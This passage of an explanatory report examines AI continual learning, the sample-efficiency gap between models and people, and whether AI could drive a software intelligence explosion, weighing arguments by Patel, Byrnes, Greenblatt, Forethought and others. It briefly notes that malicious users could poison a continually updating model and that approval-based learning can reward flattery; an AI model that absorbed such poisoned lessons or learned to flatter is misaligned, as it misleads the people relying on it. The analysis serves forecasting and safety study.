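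The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025) that even models stuck at roughly their current level could transform the economy. Companies would reorganise work around what the models do well, much as they work around the limitations of employees. He thought Patel could solve much of his own problem by giving the model a set of well-chosen examples at the start of each session. He also pointed out that few companies have put as much effort into preparing a model for one job as goes into training an American doctor, who spends four years at college, four at medical school and several more as a resident.

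Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher whose response Mowshowitz quotes, thought simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably handle Patel's podcast tasks. He also doubted that the inability to learn on the job was the main limit on most useful work. He thought poor planning or confusion was the usual reason AI agents failed at software tasks that took a person three hours.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, gives an example that shows where the two sides differ. A biologist had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, and an AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel agrees, but says it wouldn't be worth building a separate training system for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and another for the laboratory's next small task. People are valuable because they can learn these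 tasks without a training system built for each one.

So the argument depends heavily on the cost of teaching a model each small task. If an AI system could choose the training examples, run the fine-tuning and check the result for a few dollars, many of Patel's examples would no longer be obstacles. The number of training examples would still matter, because a laboratory may have only 30 difficult slides.

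### Would pooling work?

Copies of a model start with identical parameters, which seems to make sharing easy. But once two copies have learned different things, their parameters differ, and someone has to combine the changes. Suppose that 1,000 copies each learn separately and a developer then merges their changes by averaging or adding them:

| Merging rule | A lesson that one copy learned | A lesson that every copy learned |
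|---|---|---|
| Average the changes | One thousandth of its strength | Full strength |
| Add the changes | Full strength | 1,000 times too strong |

This assumes that the lessons affect different parameters. If two copies change the same parameter in opposite directions, averaging can erase both lessons.

A more practical approach is to collect the records of all the copies and train one model on them. Patel describes a version suggested by Beren Millidge, in which specialised agents bring their experience back to a central model that distils it in batches. This is close to ordinary training, so it already works for skills that many users share. The programming tool Cursor has a model called Tab that suggests edits and learns from whether programmers accept them. Patel says Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, all with the same objective. A programmer making 500 requests a day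 would need about 2,200 years to make as many as Tab handles in one day.

Pooling makes up for poor sample efficiency in common skills, but it doesn't add examples of something that happens in only one place. If one factory's pump makes a particular noise before it fails, a million copies in other factories learn nothing about it, and the central model still has to learn it from a few recordings. Patel said in June 2026 that he hadn't yet seen a model learn different things for different users in this way, because one person's sessions don't contain enough data for current training methods.

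Different users also teach conflicting lessons. One law firm may want every risk listed in a contract review, while another wants only the serious ones. If the input identifies the firm, the model can learn both preferences. Otherwise, the examples pull its parameters in different directions, and it may learn a compromise that suits neither firm. Conflicts over facts are harder to resolve. If two copies reach opposite conclusions about why customers cancel their subscriptions, someone has to find out which is right.

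Sharing what a model learns also raises privacy problems. A model trained on one client's records might reveal the client's prices or plans to a competitor. Deleting names wouldn't always help, because the secret may be a method the client uses. Keeping each client's lessons in a separate LoRA adapter protects them better, but then copies working for other clients don't learn from them. Companies would probably have to share general skills and keep local knowledge private, and many will be reluctant to share anything.

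A model that learns from everyone can also learn from people who want to harm it. Transformer warns that malicious users could easily make a constantly updating model racist, and even well-meaning users might make it forget its original training. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 a user might work with an AI for a week and then approve or reject what it learned. This would filter out some bad lessons, but people also approve of flattery and of mistakes they haven't noticed.

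Despite these problems, Patel could still be right about what would follow a full solution. A system that learned as efficiently as a person could pick up local knowledge quickly, and general lessons from one firm would often be useful in others. But his argument assumes that the hardest part has been solved, because a full solution has to include human-like sample efficiency. Greenblatt adds that if such efficient learning took a lot of computation, the system might not become superintelligent as quickly as Patel suggests.

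Patel expects a full solution to arrive gradually. In June 2025 he predicted that AI companies would release a flawed early version first. By December he thought that this version would probably come out in 2026, that rivals would soon copy it, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. He therefore doubted that the first company to make progress would pull far ahead of the others.

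### A design for a system that manages its own learning

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, think the problem has a more basic cause than the choice of training method. At present, engineers collect the data, decide when to use each kind of training and judge the results. Children do much of this for themselves. A toddler with a new toy may watch another child use it, try it out or stop to think about it.

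Their proposed system has three parts:

- System A learns from observation by predicting what it will see or hear.
- System B learns from action, by trying things and adjusting to the results.
- System M controls the other two. It monitors signals such as prediction errors and uncertainty, and decides what data to attend to, when to explore and when to replay old memories.

System A's predictions would let System B plan and avoid some blind trial and error, and System B's actions would produce more useful data for System A. World models such as Dreamer already combine the two systems in games, but engineers fix the training procedure in advance.

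System M's rules would stay the same throughout the system's life, like an instinct. To find good rules, Dupoux and colleagues propose imitating evolution and childhood with two nested searches. In the inner search, a system learns over a simulated lifetime, and the outer search adjusts System M's rules and the starting state of the other two systems, keeping what produces good learners. This could take a huge amount of computation, since judging one set of rules requires a whole lifetime of learning.

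Dupoux and colleagues call the design a blueprint and don't claim to have built it. They say that AI models learn essentially nothing after deployment, which is true of the parameters, but they overlook how much a model can learn within a session. Much of their proposal would still be useful for choosing which of the things learned in a session should be made permanent.

### What companies have released

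The continual learning available to ordinary users consists mostly of the workarounds described above. Chat assistants store notes, and Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers adapt its Gemini models with LoRA. Cursor's Tab model changes after release, but only for one narrow objective. SemiAnalysis says that selected user data has also let Cursor and Windsurf, another maker of programming tools, train their own competitive models without a leading laboratory's resources.

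Companies have made more ambitious claims. In August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that it would be solved satisfactorily in 2026. Neither statement came with an experiment that outsiders could check. Noeri, a start-up that has raised $110 million, says it is building models that learn continually from an organisation's private data. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI research, notes that Noeri has given few technical details.

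Google has published more about its designs. Titans, from December 2024, adds a small memory network to a larger model. The memory network changes its own parameters whenever it receives surprising input, while the larger model stays fixed, so new learning doesn't overwrite it. The researchers still have to show that such a memory can hold months of varied work.

Some of the clearest evidence of practical value comes from a much narrower kind of model. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual learning on maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch. Bosch introduced 25 product configurations over five years, and the prediction models had to learn each new one without getting worse at the older ones still in production. The machines produced too much sensor data to store it all and retrain repeatedly. Continual learning methods reduced cost-related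 measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives that included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. However, every configuration posed the same kind of problem and the factory's records supplied the data, whereas an office assistant would have to learn many kinds of work, often from a few corrections.

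## Would a far more sample-efficient algorithm cause a sudden jump in capability?

A new learning algorithm that matched the brain's sample efficiency could cause a sudden jump in capability if it also needed little computation to run and its early versions were too weak for anyone to use. There is little evidence on either condition. Most known methods for learning from less data require a lot of computation, but this is weak evidence about methods nobody has found.

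### The brain as proof that a better algorithm exists

Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that such a jump is likely. His argument has five steps:

1. The brain runs a learning algorithm that can master language, science and business. Byrnes thinks most of the work happens in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which has about 100 million units built to much the same plan and starts out knowing very little.
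2. The algorithm must be fairly simple, because its instructions fit in the genome and little evolution separates people from chimpanzees.
3. Language models lack this "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and more data and engineering won't supply it.
4. Researchers will eventually find it, perhaps in a small group, because the work consists of experiments on toy models.
5. Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, it will need at most about 30 person-years of further work to become superintelligent, meaning much better and faster than people at figuring things out in almost every field.

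Byrnes thinks the last step would take two years at most and might happen within one training run. By contrast, he notes, *AI 2027* forecasts that the same step would take millions of person-years of research.

Byrnes expects so little work at the end because the algorithm would already have had to do the hard part. Language models became useful early by imitating human text, but he thinks this limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would resemble AlphaZero, which started from nothing, took a long time to reach the level of a skilled player, and then passed it with hardly any change to the program. He points out that deaf children in Nicaragua with no grammatical language around them invented one.

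The genome is too small to hold a trained model, but it is still very large for a set of instructions on how to learn, which weakens the claim that the algorithm is simple. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* describes the genome's few billion bits as billions of design decisions, most of which evolution has heavily optimised, though nobody knows how many of them matter for learning.

Byrnes concedes that a profitable technology seldom appears suddenly, years after someone could have invented it. His exceptions include Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases. These show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time, but no one was spending billions of dollars a year to improve suitcases, as companies now do to improve AI.

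### How much hardware would it need?

Byrnes thinks a single gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed and train it from scratch. He relies mostly on estimates of how much computation the brain does, which he sets out in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, and says sample efficiency isn't his main reason.

The brain's synapses pass on perhaps 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> signals a second, and Byrnes treats 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second as a very cautious upper limit. An RTX 4090 gaming card can perform about 8.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second. In the same post, he argues that the synapses hold at most 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit in the card's memory.

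A critic replied that these signals are sparse and that graphics chips run neural circuits very differently from brains. A chip reaches its top speed only when it reuses each number it fetches from memory many times. If each of the 10<sup>14</sup> signals needed its own one-byte number, the card would have to fetch 100 terabytes a second, about a hundred times its limit.

Byrnes's figures for training don't quite fit a single card either. He expects training to take a thousandth of the computation used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>. Even at full speed, the card would need nearly eight years, while Byrnes suggests many months. However, he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which are data-centre chips, and those would need about three weeks.

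The gaming card is probably too small, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it. The tens of thousands of groups he has in mind could afford ten H100s. If his hardware estimate were a thousand times too low, far fewer groups could afford the training, but a large AI company still could easily. The amount of hardware needed therefore affects who could make the jump more than whether it would be sudden.

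### Would weaker versions come first?

Ryan Greenblatt replied in a comment on the post that a weaker version of the new method would appear before the complete one. Developers could combine this version with language models and run it on enormous clusters, so the method would be useful long before it was efficient. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

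He also doubts that a simple core would be quick to perfect. He says someone could explain the core of today's language models in about 30 pages, yet the models took many years to develop. Chess and Go programs also took years to improve from competent amateur to champion.

Greenblatt uses Go to estimate how much more computation an AI system might need to go from skilled to strongly superhuman. He places a skilled Go player about 2 standard deviations above the median player and a strongly superhuman program about 7.5 above it. AlphaZero gained perhaps 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computation, so he estimates that closing this gap would take 30 to 300 times as much. For AI systems that match top human experts, he expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase, and at that rate the same 5.5 would take nearly 40,000 times as much computation.

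This would slow progress if the first human-level system already used most of the available hardware. But if Byrnes were right that it needed only 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, 40,000 times as many would be 8 × 10<sup>26</sup>, or 40 times what GPT-4 used. A large company could increase its computation that much without waiting for new data centres. So the disagreement is mostly about how inefficient the first useful version would be. Greenblatt thinks it might need 1,000 times more computation than a human lifetime of learning, and that researchers would need a good while to close that gap.

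Byrnes answers that a weak version wouldn't attract attention, because language models would already do everything it could. He also doubts that imitation would help it. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means. A system that automatically repeated Bob's words would sound better but might understand less. Greenblatt thinks people do learn a lot by imitation, and that developers would find a way to use human data even if the brain's algorithm doesn't.

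Another commenter pointed out that evolution works by small steps, so each part of the brain's algorithm was probably useful when it first appeared. If there are 20 such parts, researchers might find a few, get a mediocre AI, and then spend years on the rest. But engineers copying a finished machine may add its parts in a different order. Someone who takes apart a modern steam engine and copies the pieces may have nothing that works until the last one is in place, even though steam engines developed gradually.

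The commenter's argument gives reason to think a gradual arrival is more likely, but a jump is still possible, since one of the 20 parts could provide most of the benefit. Greenblatt's point about combining methods seems stronger. AI companies have already added reinforcement learning, search and memory to language models, and they would have good reason to try a promising new learning method before it was finished.

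### Learning on the job or quick retraining?

Byrnes also thinks a good enough learner could take on a new job without a research and engineering project to adapt it. The world's 8 billion people share roughly one brain design, and a person who wants to become an industrial designer can just learn to do it. People who expect language models to lead to superintelligence disagree, and expect AI systems to do the research and engineering needed to adapt AI to each new job.

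A commenter on the post saw no important difference between an AI that updates itself as it works and one that builds practice tasks and trains on them, since both end up able to do the job.

Byrnes gave the example of running a restaurant. Engineers, human or artificial, might gather emails and files from many successful restaurateurs, or build a simulated restaurant for the AI to practise in. No human owner does that, and the project could be slow or expensive, or impossible if the records don't exist. He agreed that the distinction would hardly matter for the speed of progress if such projects were always as quick, cheap and feasible as learning on the job.

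The commenter accepted that the difference was real but expected it to have little effect on speed. A restaurant is probably easy enough for a human-level AI to run without special training. For harder work, people would also benefit from building practice material, especially if one person could learn a skill and pass it to millions of copies.

For jobs with good records, the commenter is probably right, because an AI company can spread the cost of retraining over many customers. But retraining works badly when the experience has to come from the job itself, as with a new kind of factory or a negotiation with one particular customer. Byrnes adds that people often do things nobody has done before, so there are no samples to train on. A better learner would have an advantage in such work that no amount of retraining on old records could match.

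### Does saving data always cost computation?

The 2026 post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* makes a different argument in reply to Byrnes. It argues that known ways of saving data, such as larger models, learned simulators and synthetic text, mostly require more computation, so humans' greater sample efficiency is poor evidence for an undiscovered algorithm that would save a great deal of both data and computation. Its author expects training a human-level AI to need at least a thousand times more computation than the best gaming card can provide.

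The scaling law shows why the cost matters. Suppose a new method makes each token worth *a* ordinary tokens but takes *k* times as much computation per token. The error and the total computation *C* become

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(aD)^{\beta}}, \qquad C = 6kND$$

If we write *D*<sup>*</sup> for *aD*, the error takes its usual form and *ND*<sup>*</sup> equals (*a*/*k*) × *C*/6. A developer with plenty of text and a fixed amount of computation therefore does exactly as well as one who uses the old method with *a*/*k* times as much computation.

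| Data saving, *a* | Extra computation per token, *k* | Worth this much more computation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 times |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 times |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | none |
| 5 | 128 | a loss, unless text is scarce |

The last row roughly describes the experiments of Kim and colleagues, who trained eight networks for 16 passes each and estimated a saving of about fivefold at best. GPT-4 took about 60 times as much computation to train as GPT-3. A thousandfold saving that required no extra computation would be equivalent to more than one and a half such increases, and developers could get that gain in their next training run. If the same saving required a hundred times as much computation, it would be equivalent to less than one.

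This formula covers only how well a model predicts text, so it can't be used to estimate how much a better learner would gain from its own experience, which is what Byrnes cares about most. It also understates the value of saving data in fields where data is scarce, because more computation can't make up for data that doesn't exist.

Undiscovered methods could need less computation than known ones. Researchers have tried only a small part of what is possible, mostly by modifying the same kind of network. One exception to the usual pattern is the cellular automata experiment, in which brief training on artificial patterns reduced both the text and the computation that the model later needed. The switch from LSTMs to transformers also saved a great deal of computation, so a new design can be better without using more of it.

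The idea of a trade-off between data and computation has some theoretical support, but no proof. Commenters on the post discussed Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. It learns from very little data but needs infinite computation, and practical approximations tend to need a great deal too. This shows that someone with unlimited computation could save a lot of data, but not that saving data always takes so much computation.

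The brain is the best counterexample. If it does 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, it does about 10<sup>24</sup> in 30 years, a twentieth of the number used to train GPT-4, and it learns from far less text. But that total leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the brain's learning algorithm. So a learner that needs little compute and data is physically possible, but we don't know how hard it would be to discover one.

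The post and Byrnes also differ on how close existing methods are to learning as people do. The post gives about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, the Atari program, could learn to drive as well as a person from around two years of varied real driving. This version would need more than a thousand times the memory in a current Tesla. Byrnes thinks no existing algorithm could learn as people do, even with more computation than anyone can afford.

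*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* claims that there is little room to improve on brains, which are already close to the best possible balance of speed, energy and ability, and that progress with more computation is largely smooth. A reader objected that the same reasoning would seem to rule out the large difference between chimpanzees and people. Even if brains are near this limit, AI systems that still learn far less efficiently than people could make a large jump just by catching up.

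### The same gap as a reason for long timelines

Yarrow Bouchard starts from the same gap and concludes that human-level AI is far away. In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), Bouchard puts the chance of artificial general intelligence before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. The essay's main example is StarCraft. Bouchard assumes, very generously, that a professional needs 23 years of continuous play to reach that level, and compares this with 60,000 years for AlphaStar, which would mean people learn more than 2,500 times faster. AlphaStar's published settings imply about 13,300 years, which would reduce the figure to around 580.

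Bouchard gives several reasons why more data and computation can't make up for this:

- Increasing reinforcement learning by as much again as companies already have would take five times the world's yearly electricity, according to Ord's calculations.
- Many jobs leave few records. Privacy rules make recordings of psychotherapy scarce even for training human therapists.
- AI systems can't yet learn from video as language models learn from text.
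- Most work keeps changing, so a system that needs thousands of examples will always be out of date. Top StarCraft players could study AlphaStar's habits and adapt, but AlphaStar couldn't adapt to them.

The shortage of records is a serious problem for any inefficient learner. The other points are weaker than they were. Dreamer 4 learned much of how Minecraft works from video, though Minecraft is a far simpler world than ours. GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than people did, so adapting to an unfamiliar situation doesn't always take thousands of examples.

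Even if Bouchard is right that scaling will fail, the forecast also depends on nobody finding a better method by 2032. Bouchard writes that such a discovery could come soon or take much longer than 100 years, and that nobody knows which. That uncertainty doesn't fit odds as low as 1 in 1,000. If the discovery were equally likely in every year and took 100 years on average, the chance of it arriving within seven years would be about 7%. For the chance to be only 0.1%, the average wait would have to be about 7,000 years. Bouchard could reply that several discoveries have to come first, which would lower the chance in the early years, but the essay doesn't show that it would fall that far.

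Byrnes and Bouchard both think that human-level AI requires a new kind of algorithm. Byrnes guesses that superintelligence is probably 5 to 25 years away, but admits that nobody knows. A large gap in sample efficiency shows how much a new algorithm could help, but is almost no use for predicting when someone will discover it.

Companies could quickly adopt such an algorithm if someone discovered it. Another commenter on the 2026 post noted that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers became a central part of training for every leading model during 2025. The commenter thought developers could scale up a better learner within a year once someone had a working prototype.

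### Companies betting on a better learner

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in a November 2025 interview that AI models generalise dramatically worse than people. He said evolution might explain why people see and move so well, but that reading, mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He took people's ability to learn these things reliably as a sign that they have a better learning algorithm.

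This is a good reply to the claim that human efficiency comes mostly from inherited knowledge, but general abilities could also carry over to new subjects. A child starting algebra already understands objects, quantities and instructions, and can ask a teacher for help.

Sutskever expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years. He imagined releasing something like a very bright and eager 15-year-old, which would know little about any profession but could learn to be a programmer or a doctor. In his picture, the jump in capability would come over the months after release, as copies learned different jobs. Byrnes similarly expects a superintelligence to lack some knowledge at first. It might know nothing about cryptocurrency, then spend a day studying it and understand it better than any human expert.

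Several companies now work on better learning algorithms, including the start-ups Flapping Airplanes and Core Automation. Q Labs, which publishes its methods through the Slowrun contest, announced a tenfold data saving in March 2026, but achieving it took much more computation. That is the kind of saving one would expect from the 2026 post, and it is far smaller than the one Byrnes has in mind.

Byrnes thinks that searching for a replacement for language models is the most dangerous kind of AI research. He complains that researchers often present this work as a safer alternative, using words such as "robustness" and "controllability", and that campaigns against language models may help them do so. He sees little hope of regulating people who experiment with small models and publish the results.

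### What forecasting models assume

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines for the foundation Open Philanthropy estimated when developers could afford to train a transformative AI system. One of its methods, the lifetime anchor, assumes that training will take about as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up. In its simplest form, the calculation is

$$10^{15}\ \text{operations per second} \times 10^{9}\ \text{seconds} = 10^{24}\ \text{operations}$$

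A billion seconds is about 32 years. Cotra gave this method only 5% of the weight in her overall forecast. She gave 10% to another method, which was based on all the computation in evolution and produced an estimate of about 10<sup>41</sup> operations.

GPT-4 used 20 times the lifetime figure and still didn't learn as a person does, so that much computation isn't enough without the right algorithm. The lifetime anchor may be more useful for estimating when researchers can afford to search for that algorithm. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, perhaps a human lifetime's worth, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030. A university group could then run many brain-scale experiments. The commenter put the chance of human-level AI within ten years at about 20% even if current progress stalls.

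Others asked why one lifetime should be the right amount, since evolution had far more data. Byrnes gives the anchor more weight than Cotra did. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, he estimated a more than 25% chance that training a brain-like AI from scratch would cost under $10 million.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, published a model that combines training computation and the quality of training methods into one quantity, called effective compute. In this model, training methods improve steadily with research effort, and faster once AI systems do much of the research. Capabilities can still rise very quickly, but because research speeds up rather than because of one great discovery. An algorithm like the one Byrnes expects would suddenly increase effective compute in a way the model's equations don't predict.

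Neither approach helps much in estimating the chance of a breakthrough. With Cotra's method, forecasters can account for a very efficient learner by giving the lifetime anchor more weight, but they have to choose the weight themselves. A model based on steady trends leaves such a learner out unless someone adds it by hand. The forecasts are therefore probably too confident if they treat the pace of recent improvement as the only source of uncertainty about algorithms.

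### Would newcomers or leaders gain more?

Byrnes expects a cheap algorithm to put powerful AI within reach of small groups. Tucker and colleagues agree that better sample efficiency lets more organisations reach any given level of skill, which they call the access effect. But greater efficiency also improves the results of companies that already have a lot of data, and this performance effect can make the leaders stronger.

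A moderate improvement in sample efficiency can give one company a monopoly, while a very large one lets competitors enter the market. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a self-driving system is safe enough to sell once it has the equivalent of 2 million hours of driving, and that the leader has 1 million hours and a newcomer has 100,000. If a new method makes each hour worth three, only the leader can sell its cars, but if it makes each hour worth 30, both companies can.

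Large companies also earn more from the same improvement. A recommendation algorithm that raises use of a service by 5% is worth much more to a company with a billion customers than to one with a thousand. If customers choose only the best product, an improvement that every company receives doesn't change which company they choose.

Small gains near perfection can be valuable too. A system that succeeds 99% of the time completes 99 tasks on average before its first failure, while one that succeeds 99.9% of the time completes 999. A leading system that improves from 99% to 99.9% may gain more than a newcomer that improves from 60% to 80%, because customers can start to leave the leading system unsupervised.

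Tucker and colleagues assume that everyone can use the new method, and they leave out the cost of computation. If one group instead kept secret a powerful algorithm that needed little computation, that group could overtake companies with far more data, as Byrnes fears. If the method became public but needed enormous amounts of computation, the companies with the largest data centres would gain most.

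## Can AI automate AI research without learning as efficiently as people?

People may be able to leave the search for a better learning algorithm to AI. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel writes that AI companies plan to do this to handle jobs that ordinary training can't prepare a model for. They intend to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers solve the sample efficiency problem. The first step has to work with today's data-hungry methods, so the plan is circular if good AI research already requires learning as efficiently as a person.

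AI research is an unusually good job to automate with such methods. Forethought points out that an AI company can see where its models fail at its own research, then build demonstrations, tests and practice tasks that target those failures. Its researchers can help until the models surpass them, and the company has to do this for only one occupation.

### What a software intelligence explosion is

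In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems keep accelerating AI progress on fixed hardware by improving software. Software here includes network designs, training methods, training data and the programs that connect a model to its tools. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes two opposing forces. Better software lets a company run more and better automated researchers on the same chips, and they improve the software further. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Progress accelerates only if the first force is stronger.

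Automating research could therefore speed up progress without causing an explosion. A company that suddenly had a hundred times as many researchers would get a burst of improvements, but each later improvement might take longer than the one before.

In its September 2026 essay on data bottlenecks, Forethought starts the explosion at "AI-human parity", the point at which a company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers (who would have no AI newer than 2020). Forethought guesses that people and AI together would then supply perhaps ten times as much thinking as the people alone. If thinking accounts for half of research progress and computation for the other half, software would improve about three times as fast (10<sup>0.5</sup>), and AI overall about twice as fast. Forethought calls these numbers very rough.

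Forethought expects AI to match people at AI research while still learning much less efficiently than they do, because AI will be faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable. People would keep doing the parts of the work where data is scarce. Without them, AI would have to rely on constant testing and a huge amount of computation.

A reader of the essay doubted that this would be enough. Research taste, the judgement of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, has to adapt as the field changes. Researchers can't wait for thousands of examples of good judgement about a technique invented last month. If taste is essential, an explosion may not happen until AI learns about as efficiently as people do.

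Forethought thinks a lack of data could significantly delay parity. Companies have plenty of code to train on but few records of good research judgement, and if reinforcement learning keeps producing narrow gains, they may have to build practice tasks for most parts of the job. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance organisation GovAI, similarly argues in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that the need for data will definitely slow an intelligence explosion, because AI can't master research without it. Forethought is more confident in its claims about what happens after parity.

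### Techniques that nobody has written about

Models have learned a lot about the transformer because people have written so much about it, but nobody will have written about a technique that an AI system has just invented. Forethought expects that an AI that matches people at using current methods could fall below them again once it replaces those methods with its own. Forethought calls this the paradigm tax.

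To learn an unfamiliar technique, the next model would need training data with many varied examples of the technique in use, not just the AI's own write-up. AI could generate these examples, but models often learn less well from AI-written text than from human text. Companies could pay to generate them anyway, or improve how models learn in context. They could also avoid unfamiliar techniques, but then they would miss some of the best ones.

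People also have to learn new techniques, and nobody has years of experience with one that was just invented. Forethought thinks AI will eventually be much better than people at learning them, since thousands of copies can practise a new method at once.

### Data better than any expert's

Companies have improved training data mainly by raising more of it to the level of top human experts. For example, OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as demonstrations.

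Above that level, an AI system would have nobody to copy, so it would have to make a better demonstration than any it had seen, for example by working on a problem for much longer than usual and then training on the result. Forethought thinks this will work, because setting a hard problem and checking an answer are easier than solving the problem. Experts already build practice tasks that they couldn't solve themselves. But Forethought expects progress to be slower than when companies could buy better data from people.

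Forecasts of an intelligence explosion extrapolate from past improvements in software, and better data may account for a large share of those improvements. Forethought says that if better data becomes much harder to get, such forecasts, including its own, have been too aggressive.

The paper argues that the amount of data probably isn't a serious obstacle, because researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment, and on fixed hardware they couldn't keep training on ever larger datasets anyway. Overall, it considers data problems unlikely to make the explosion take more than twice as long.

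### Why slower steps can still speed up

Forethought argues that both problems make every step of progress harder by about the same proportion, so each step can still be shorter than the one before. Suppose three successive research advances would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months, each two thirds as long as the last. If a lack of good data makes each take 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, and each is still two thirds as long as the last. If the pattern continued forever, the whole series would take 54 months instead of 36.

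Now let the handicap change. If *q* is the ratio between successive steps without a handicap, and *h*<sub>n</sub> is the factor by which the handicap lengthens step *n*, progress accelerates only while

$$q\,\frac{h_{n+1}}{h_n} < 1$$

With *q* = 2/3, acceleration ends once the factor grows by 50% from one step to the next. The table gives the length of each step in months:

| Handicap | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Result |
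|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 8 | 5.3 | 3.6 | Accelerates |
| Factor stays at 1.5 | 18 | 12 | 8 | 5.3 | Accelerates equally |
| Factor starts at 1.5 and grows 20% a step | 18 | 14.4 | 11.5 | 9.2 | Accelerates less |
| Factor starts at 1.5 and grows 50% a step | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | Steady |
| Factor starts at 1.5 and grows 80% a step | 18 | 21.6 | 25.9 | 31.1 | Slows down |
| Fixed delay of 6 months per step | 18 | 14 | 11.3 | 9.6 | Levels off at 6 months |

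So Forethought's conclusion depends on the handicap not compounding. The essay gives an argument for this but no measurements.

The assumption is reasonable for the missing human writing, because the handicap stops growing once none of that writing applies to current methods. Until then, the handicap grows as the writing goes out of date. If it is absent in the first step and 50% from the second onwards, the steps take 12, 12, 8 and 5.3 months, which delays the acceleration by one step.

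The assumption is weaker for data above the human level. Forethought says that improving data beyond that level is no harder than reaching it, apart from the usual difficulty of finding improvements. But the past trend mostly reflects the cost of getting good data from people. We have no such trend for making better data from scratch, and each rise in quality might take far more computation than the last. If the extra computation doubled the handicap at every step, progress in this example would slow.

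Progress could also be faster than the measured trend once AI has passed the human level. Forethought notes in a footnote that data may already be getting harder to improve as it approaches that level, in which case the trend includes that difficulty. Forethought finds this possibility less likely, because copying existing expertise seems quite different from creating it.

The last row matters where something can't be hurried, such as a long training run. The 2025 Forethought report suggests that better algorithms could shorten training runs too. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines a separate objection, that research needs large experiments and a fixed amount of hardware limits how many a company can run. Forethought also accepts that many software improvements may help only with more training computation, and that this could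 very plausibly block an explosion even if data were never a limit.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how much AI has to help AI research before progress accelerates without more people or hardware. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1$$

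The first number is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, *g*<sub>A</sub>, divided by the growth rate of research effort, *g*<sub>R</sub>. Both are assumed to have tripled each year, so the ratio is 1. The second, *ε*, is the proportional increase in research effort when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The third is the increase in the index when training becomes 2.7 times as efficient, which is about 6.5 points.

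Progress therefore sustains its own acceleration if each extra point raises research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than the model available in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

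Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and engineering is only part of research, so the true value may be well below 9%. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became steadily more useful. If the first eight points had added nothing, the last eight would have added about 19% each, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain too. Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI review was that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. At that rate, with the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. At Patel and Han's rate of 1.57 times a year, it rises to nearly 40%. Ho's estimate counts better data as progress, so it may be a poor guide to progress beyond the level of human experts if much of that data comes from them. In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the people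 who wrote the paper call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

The condition does not directly include sample efficiency. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly argues that improvement begins to amplify itself at a stability boundary rather than at a particular level of intelligence. An AI could cross that boundary while learning far less efficiently than a person if it was useful enough to researchers in other ways.

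It could also cross the boundary only briefly. Suppose two parts of training cost the same and AI can improve only one. Making that part 100 times cheaper would cut the total cost by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts, and expect AI to help most where checking an improvement takes few resources. They also think an acceleration might be confined to work like programming and mathematics and not reach most other jobs.

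### What the AI companies measure

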